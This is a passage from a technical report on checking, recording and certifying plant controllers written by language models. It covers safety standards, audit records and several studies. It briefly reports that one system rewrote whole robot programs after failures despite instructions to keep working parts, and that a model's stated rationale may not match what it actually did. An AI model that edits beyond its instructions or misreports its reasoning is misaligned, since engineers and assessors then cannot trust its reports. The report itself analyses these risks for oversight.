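The rationale goes out of date too, and no test fails when it does. Siboni and colleagues describe their program as slowing the rolls at 70% force. If an engineer changes the threshold to 60%, that description becomes false, and the search log won't contain a reason for the new number because the model didn't choose it. The engineer should correct or delete every comment that the edit affects, and give the reason for the new number in the change record.

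Having a model write a new description with every edit only partly solves this. *LEMCA* (2026), a system that searches for controllers which switch between modes, prompts the model for a description along with the exact pieces of code to find and replace. This keeps the edit small and gives each new version its own description. But comments outside the replaced code stay unchanged, even if the edit has made them false, and the new description still needs checking.

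### Keeping several controllers

An engineer can keep several programs instead of choosing one. Siboni and colleagues also built portfolios, which are sets of programs. For each job, they simulate every program in the set and pick the best. To build a portfolio, they started with the best single program, then repeatedly added whichever program most improved the average of the best scores across jobs.

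This procedure favours programs with different strengths. Suppose program A scores 60 and 10 on two jobs, B scores 58 and 8, and C scores 5 and 50. B has a higher average than C, but adding B to A leaves the average best score at 35, while adding C raises it to 55.

Siboni and colleagues chose four programs this way, using the 81 ordinary cases, and tested them on 42 unfamiliar jobs. The best single program failed to finish five of these jobs. The four-program portfolio, from the same pool of 18, failed on one. The average scores also improved:

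| Jobs | Hand-coded controller | Best single program | Portfolio of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of 2 to 4 mm | 33.1 | −17.2 | 49.1 |
| Limits of 10 to 15 mm per pass | 32.5 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| Several changes at once | 59.5 | 26.9 | 53.6 |
| All 42 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 58.7 |

The simple hand-coded controller still did better than the portfolio on the jobs that combined several changes. Including it as a fifth member would add almost no overhead.

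A portfolio avoids a fault in one program without anybody having to find or repair it, which is an advantage over editing. But it relies on the simulator both to search for programs and to choose one for each job. If the simulator underestimates torque at high speed, the selection will tend to favour programs that benefit from the error. The scores also penalise overloads but don't rule them out, so the engineer should first discard any program that overloads the simulated mill on the job and then pick the best of the rest. Each program in the portfolio also needs its own reading and testing, since any of them may run the mill.

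### Seeding the search with expert rules

Engineers can also influence a design before it exists by giving the search a program to start from. Hu and colleagues compared searches that started from a simple hand-written program with searches that started from nothing:

| Model | Lunar Lander, no seed | Lunar Lander, seeded | Car Racing, no seed | Car Racing, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.667 | 1.090 | 91.96 | 98.07 |
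| GPT-5-mini | 1.013 | 1.065 | 100 | 100 |

On the lander, the seed helped the weaker model a great deal but the stronger one only slightly. With current models, an expert's starting program may matter even less on tasks this simple, though it could still help on a plant the model knows little about.

The hot-rolling study tried something similar with programs the model had written itself. In one campaign of 15 searches, the model could see the three best programs so far in each new search. The typical search did better than in an unseeded campaign, with a median best score of 41.7 instead of 35.1. But the best program overall scored 48.3, compared with 51.6 without seeding. With only one campaign of each kind, the lower maximum could easily be chance. The examples could also have kept the model close to designs it had already found.

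Neither study measured whether the rules in a seed survive the search. In Hu and colleagues' lander program, the search tripled the hand-written threshold for firing the side engines. Because the search can alter a seed, an engineer who needs a rule to survive has to put it where the search can't change it, as Siboni and colleagues did with the action mask.

### Systems that accept, revise or reject changes

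Models can also make the edits. Tripathi and colleagues use one model to write a robot controller and another to improve the prompt or edit the code directly when a test fails. But the model may change more than the faulty part. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in RATs, an existing system that writes programs for a robot arm. After a failure, RATs rewrites the whole program, although its prompt says to keep what worked. In 493 of 574 retries that followed a diagnosed failure (86%), it also changed code outside the failed step. An engineer who asks a model to repair the finishing rule should therefore compare the whole program with the old version, or accept only the replacement lines.

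RegHarness adds a second role for the same model, an auditor that can accept, rewrite or reject each plan and each piece of code before it runs. The simulator then resets the scene, replays the steps already accepted and tries the new one. A fixed rule keeps the new step only if both the auditor and a separate verifier approve it. Liu and colleagues also had a coding agent improve the library of skills, the ready-made functions that the robot programs call. They tested the two changes separately and together on 180 simulated trials:

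| | Original skills | Improved skills |
|---|---|---|
| Original RATs loop | 71 successes | 135 successes |
| Auditor and fixed rule | 105 successes | 158 successes |

The improved skills added 64 successes with the original loop but only 53 with the new one. Parts of a controller can interact in the same way, so removing one branch may seem harmless only because another compensates for it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the auditor's effect, since the new loop also had longer time limits and different prompts. The auditor rewrote 67% of the plans and 49% of the code drafts. Liu and colleagues attribute five of the 75 failures with the new loop and the original skills to the added controls. Two of the five followed a rewrite by the auditor, and in the other three an automatic check rejected a good grasp. On a real robot arm, the full system succeeded in 28 of 45 trials, against 21 for RATs,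 but the difference could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues' method for changing the skills would suit controllers well. The coding agent put each change behind a switch that was off by default. With the switch off, the code had to match the previous version's behaviour byte for byte. The researchers then decided which switches to turn on, and in one round they turned on 41 of 55. They didn't compare their selection with turning on all 55, so we can't tell from the experiment what their judgement contributed. An engineer could put the finishing tolerance behind such a switch and confirm that the program returns the same actions as before on every stored test when the switch is off.

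### Keeping the structure and tuning the numbers

In process control, engineers often keep a controller's structure and adjust only its numbers. *When control meets large language models* describes an offline version of this, where a model proposes the numbers and a person or a simulation evaluates them. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional optimization software for the tuning instead. GPT-5.4 first wrote a controller for a simulated gas heater. The controller adjusts the outlet flow to control pressure and the heat input to control temperature, which makes physical sense. The software then tuned four numbers, two for each control loop, and left everything else fixed.

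After 55 simulated trials, the error score had fallen by 26.5%. Most of the improvement came from pressure, where the average error fell by 33%, compared with 6% for temperature. The drawback was that the valve and heater moved more. One pressure setting ended at the highest value the software could try, so the best value may be higher.

The error score multiplies the average error by the largest error, which should discourage big swings. But the test moves each target suddenly by 0.1, so the largest error is at least about 0.1 whatever the controller does. The largest error barely changed during tuning, so the score mostly measured the average.

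This workflow also sends faulty code back to the model for repair. It checks whether each file runs and contains the functions later steps need, but Luna Rueda and colleagues point out that passing these checks doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. A user can inspect the final report, ask for changes and confirm the controller. However, the study covers only one process and one run, and it didn't test whether a user's review improves the result.

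### Whether engineers' edits make a design safer

No study has measured whether engineers' edits make a generated controller safer. The closest result is from Bosio and Mueller, who added two lines to a program and made it catch the ball more often. They measured performance on a toy problem, using a system they had built themselves, and left studies with users to future work. Liu and colleagues counted completed tasks, and Luna Rueda and colleagues measured tracking error.

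Such a study would be fairly easy to run with the hot-rolling programs. Researchers could give engineers a program with a known fault to edit, and give only some of them the rationale. They could then count overloads and unfinished jobs on simulated cases the engineers had not seen. They could also look for edits like the 1 mm minimum, which is sensible and satisfies the proposed progress rule but still leaves the slab 0.4 mm too thick.

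## Recording the evidence for a safety assessment

An engineer who has kept, edited or replaced parts of a controller usually has to persuade somebody else that the result is safe. In industries where a fault can hurt people, that person is often a safety assessor who did not work on the design or see the search run. The assessor examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Siboni and colleagues ran their hot-rolling program only in simulation, so it has not needed a safety case, but it is a good example of what one would have to cover.

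### What an assessor asks for

Assessors want to trace every safety requirement forwards to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If the mill's owner had required that no pass exceed the torque limit, tracing forwards would have shown that no code implements this requirement, because the hot-rolling program never uses its torque reading. Tracing backwards from the branch for splitting the last reduction would have shown that no test runs it, because no permitted input reaches it. But tracing would have missed the stall, because nobody had written a requirement that the slab keep getting thinner.

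An assessor also expects review by somebody independent of the design. The degree of independence expected rises with the possible harm, up to review by a separate organisation. An engineer who wrote the prompt, picked the winning program and edited its thresholds does not count as independent, even though a model wrote most of the code.

Changes need their own evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, lists the steps as analysing the impact of the change, rechecking the changed and affected parts, and repeating whole-system tests as far as necessary. For the edit involving the 0.001 mm finishing tolerance, the impact analysis would have to include the limit on reduction per pass, because the edit invalidates a proof of that limit.

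Finally, the assessor asks how far to trust the tools. According to UL (2024), a testing and certification company, IEC 61508 classifies a tool as T2 if it can fail to reveal a fault in the program but can't introduce one. A test coverage tool is an example. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the running code and can introduce faults. The standard requires evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

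A language model that writes a controller fits the T3 description, but no document specifies which program Gemini 2.5 Pro should return for a given prompt. The software that audited the hot-rolling programs is T2, and its false proofs for 63 programs are a typical T2 failure. The simulator is harder to classify because it resembles a test tool, but its scores decided which programs survived and so contributed indirectly to the code. Siboni and colleagues propose also using the audit as a filter during the search. This would remove bad programs earlier, but the audit would then help shape the code, so an assessor would want a separate check at the end.

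### How far four standards can accept the code

None of the four main standards has special rules for code from a language model. They ask for evidence about the finished software and the process that produced it:

| Standard | Main demand | Consequence for model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | Traced requirements, prescribed design and test methods, evidence for tools | Possible if the team can verify the program, but the model itself is very hard to justify as a tool |
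| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Similar, with a confidence level for each tool | Easier if later checks would catch the model's mistakes |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | A search for hazards in functions that work as designed | The same search, whoever wrote the code |
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Code traced to detailed requirements, with measured test coverage | Possible without qualifying the model if the team fully verifies its output |

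ISO 26262's part on supporting processes covers change management, verification, documentation and confidence in software tools. According to Renesas, a chip maker, a team sets each tool's confidence level by judging how the tool could affect the product and how likely its errors are to be detected. If later steps would almost certainly catch the errors, the tool needs no formal qualification.

This is probably the most practical way to use a language model, but the later steps have to be good. Human review alone would not be enough, since the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment missed half of the faulty assertions. Qualifying the model instead would be difficult, because its provider can change it at any time and rarely reveals how it was built.

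ISO 21448 deals with failures that happen because a design is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. The stall on the 2 mm job is a good example from outside the car industry, since the program ran exactly as written. Teams have to look for situations that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't thought of. Model Engineering Solutions, a vendor in this field, notes that many of the standards related to ISO 26262 include little guidance on managing tools.

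DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A team could therefore accept model-written code by verifying it as thoroughly as code written by hand. Supplying the requirements would be harder, because programmers working to DO-178C write code from detailed requirements, whereas the hot-rolling search optimised a score. The team would have to justify the 25 K threshold for waiting times after the fact. It would also have to remove the branch that never runs, because the standard doesn't allow dead code in the product.

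Python is another obstacle because it checks types only while a program is running. The IEC 61508 tables recommend a strongly typed language, and a restricted subset of it, so that tools can catch many mistakes before the program runs. A team would probably translate the controller into another language, and the assessor would also want evidence about the translation.

### New guidance and EU law

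The clearest guidance on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It then sorts uses of AI by role and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. A model that only helps to develop a function which later makes automatic decisions has usage level B1. The technology itself falls into one of three classes:

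- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards need additional requirements and methods.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The class depends on whether the team classifies the model or the program. A large language model probably belongs in class III. The hot-rolling program is a short list of comparisons and formulas, and TR 5469 allows class I for machine-learned parameters that people have analysed and verified. By analogy, a readable controller could qualify as class I if the safety case relies on the program and not on the model that wrote it. TR 5469 doesn't discuss this case, so an assessor could disagree.

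The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026. The second edition (2010) still applies. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a mandatory annex on confidence in development tools but leaves AI to outside guidance. According to BSI, the UK's standards body, the draft first part covers class II technology only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

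That specification matters most here because, according to BSI, its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. But it isn't ready. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800 for AI inside vehicles, but BSI says this document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

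EU law mainly regulates the product. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A finished program with fixed rules doesn't seem to fit that category, but the general duties on control systems still apply. These include recording each version of safety software installed after the machine is sold and keeping that record for five years after the installation.

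The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people. A model-written controller does not fit clearly into either category, because its rules are fixed but no person defined them. The language model that wrote the controller is clearly an AI system, but a manufacturer would need legal advice on whether the Act covers the controller itself.

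### Driving code tested before review

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, tried out part of such a process. The team, from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, had language models write Python code for a function that changes lanes when braking can't prevent a collision. Before any engineer read a program, a simulator ran it through seven traffic scenarios:

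- In three, another car cuts in and brakes when it is only 0.4 seconds ahead. A skilled driver needs about 0.75 seconds to react.
- In two more, a vehicle also blocks the lane to the left.
- The last two check that the car doesn't change lanes without a reason.

Software turned the simulator's logs into a plain-language report, and the model then had one chance to correct its program. GPT-4 wrote 20 first versions and 20 corrections, and two of the 40 programs passed all seven tests. One was a correction of a program that had passed only four tests, so the feedback clearly helped there. But six corrections failed to run in some or all of the scenarios. None of the five open models produced a program that passed every test. All these models are old, and current ones would very likely do much better.

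Testing programs first saves engineers from reading ones that crash in the simulator. In the process Nouri and colleagues describe in the preprint, the engineer then reviews the code, logs, visualisation and test report, and attaches the selected code and related material to the description of the function. This is a sensible start to an audit record, but the study didn't measure whether it saves review time or helps reviewers find faults. Eleven experts from two car makers watched a recorded demonstration. Seven called the tool very useful and four called it useful. They also stressed that people must review and test any code meant for production.

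For a safety case, the main weakness is that the same seven scenarios were used both to guide the corrections and to judge which programs had succeeded. An assessor would want results from scenarios that the model had never received feedback on. Nouri and colleagues did not use any of the code in production, and they say the tool would first need qualification.

### What goes in the record

The record for a model-written controller needs at least these items:

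| Item | What to keep | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, settings and full prompt | Where the design came from and what the model had seen |
| Search log | Every candidate, repair and score, in order | How the search arrived at this program |
| Code version | The exact file, its libraries and a fingerprint | Which program the other evidence concerns |
| Proofs | Properties, input ranges, assumptions and tool versions | That this version has those properties within those ranges |
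| Test results | Inputs, expected and actual results, coverage | How this version behaved in the cases tested |
| Reviewer's decisions | Name, date, objections and reasons | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why |
| Rationale | The original text, with a verdict on each claim | What the model said the design was for |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the program file, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. Every proof and test result should carry the fingerprint of the program it concerns. If somebody later moves the speed threshold from 70% to 60% of the force limit, the new program's fingerprint will no longer match the one on earlier results, so the assessor can see which results are out of date.

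LHP, an engineering consultancy, warns that an AI-written item with no date, prompt or model identity fails as evidence for a safety case even if it is correct. This seems too strict for a program a team can prove and test from scratch. But the prompt still matters, because it shows which tests were independent. For the hot-rolling program, good results on the eight scenarios the search optimised for are much weaker evidence than results on the 42 unfamiliar jobs.

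The team has to save the search log while the search runs, because the prompt alone isn't enough to repeat the search later. The model's output can vary from run to run, and a provider can withdraw a model.

### The rationale as a statement of intent

A rationale belongs in the record as a statement of what the design is meant to do, not as evidence that the code does it. If an assessor accepted the hot-rolling comment about splitting the last reduction as evidence, the safety case would include the false claim that the mill makes two gentle passes. Treated as a statement of intent, the comment gives an engineer something to test. The record should then show that the comment failed the test and what the engineer decided about the split.

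The rationale has limited authority even as a statement of intent, because it may not report what led the model to the code and because the mill's requirements aren't the model's to set. A person has to adopt the two-pass rule as a requirement before anyone traces code to it.

Safety cases rely on expert judgement. A human expert's judgement should count for more than a capable model's because an assessor can check the expert's qualifications, question them about the design and hold them responsible for the answer. Genorma notes that the draft first part of IEC 61508 has more detailed requirements on people's competence. A good test record for the model could narrow the gap between it and a human expert.

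### Programs that come with justifications

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* that a coding system should deliver a justification with every program, because many users can't read code and formal proofs take expert effort. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who built DocPrism.) This is a good argument for controllers too, since a metallurgist may know exactly how long a slab should wait between passes but be unable to follow the Python that sets the time.

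They require the justification to have cognitive alignment and semantic faithfulness. Cognitive alignment means that a non-expert can follow it. Semantic faithfulness means that it reflects the system's internal process and that software can check it against the code.

Xu, Feng and colleagues give the example of a website that should accept only .png pictures. The program checks the file's extension but saves the file even if the check fails. A model might detect the check and label the program safe. They propose linking each part of the model's justification to specific pieces of code, turning the reasoning into formal rules, and comparing those rules with what the program does. The comparison would show that a forbidden file still gets through. They also suggest rewarding models during training for justifications that stay consistent when somebody rewrites the code without changing its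 behaviour.

This is a proposal, with no reported experiments. Semantic faithfulness also combines the rationale's agreement with the code and its faithfulness to the process that produced the code, which need different evidence. Agreement with the code is more useful for a safety case.

To count in a safety case, each statement in a justification would need a link to a requirement and to particular lines of code, along with a test or proof that could show it to be false. A tool or person independent of the model would have to supply the check, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the code changed. For example, "the program never rolls the slab below its target thickness" could cite the relevant requirement, the lines that choose the reduction and a proof covering those lines. The proof would be the evidence, and the sentence would help the assessor find and understand it. Such a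 justification would save teams much of the tracing they now do by hand.

### Comments that people must write

The compiler for Rust, a programming language, normally rules out many memory errors, but programmers can mark code as unsafe and take responsibility for it themselves. A safety comment then explains why the code is sound. The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* bans safety comments, documentation and descriptions of changes that a language model originally created, however much a person edits them afterwards. It allows model-written code under strict conditions, which include tests, disclosure and a reviewer who has agreed in advance. A model may review a change, but its review can't replace a person's.

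Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished contribution used to indicate that somebody had put effort into it and understood it, but no longer does. Likewise, a controller's rationale can be fluent even if nobody involved understands the program. An engineer who had to explain the hot-rolling program's two-pass branch without help would have to work out when it runs, and would probably discover that it never does.

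The rule has drawbacks, since comments written by people take time and can also be false. Some of the reasons for the policy concern the project's community more than its code. The policy covers only the project's main repository and the teams that adopted it, and its authors admit that they can't enforce many of its clauses. It is also too new for anyone to know whether it reduces errors. For a controller, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the model's rationale in the record unchanged and have the responsible engineer write a separate explanation of every controller rule that affects safety.

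The Rust project's *Writing LLM-created code* asks contributors to disclose how far they used a model and for what purpose, such as whether it came up with the idea or only implemented it. A safety record should also state which model was used, which the guide doesn't ask for. The guide also lists questions for contributors to ask themselves, several of which would suit a controller's reviewer: why this is the right fix, which behaviour stays unchanged and which test establishes that, and what the contributor is still unsure about. For the hot-rolling program, the last answer would have to include what happens when the torque is too high.
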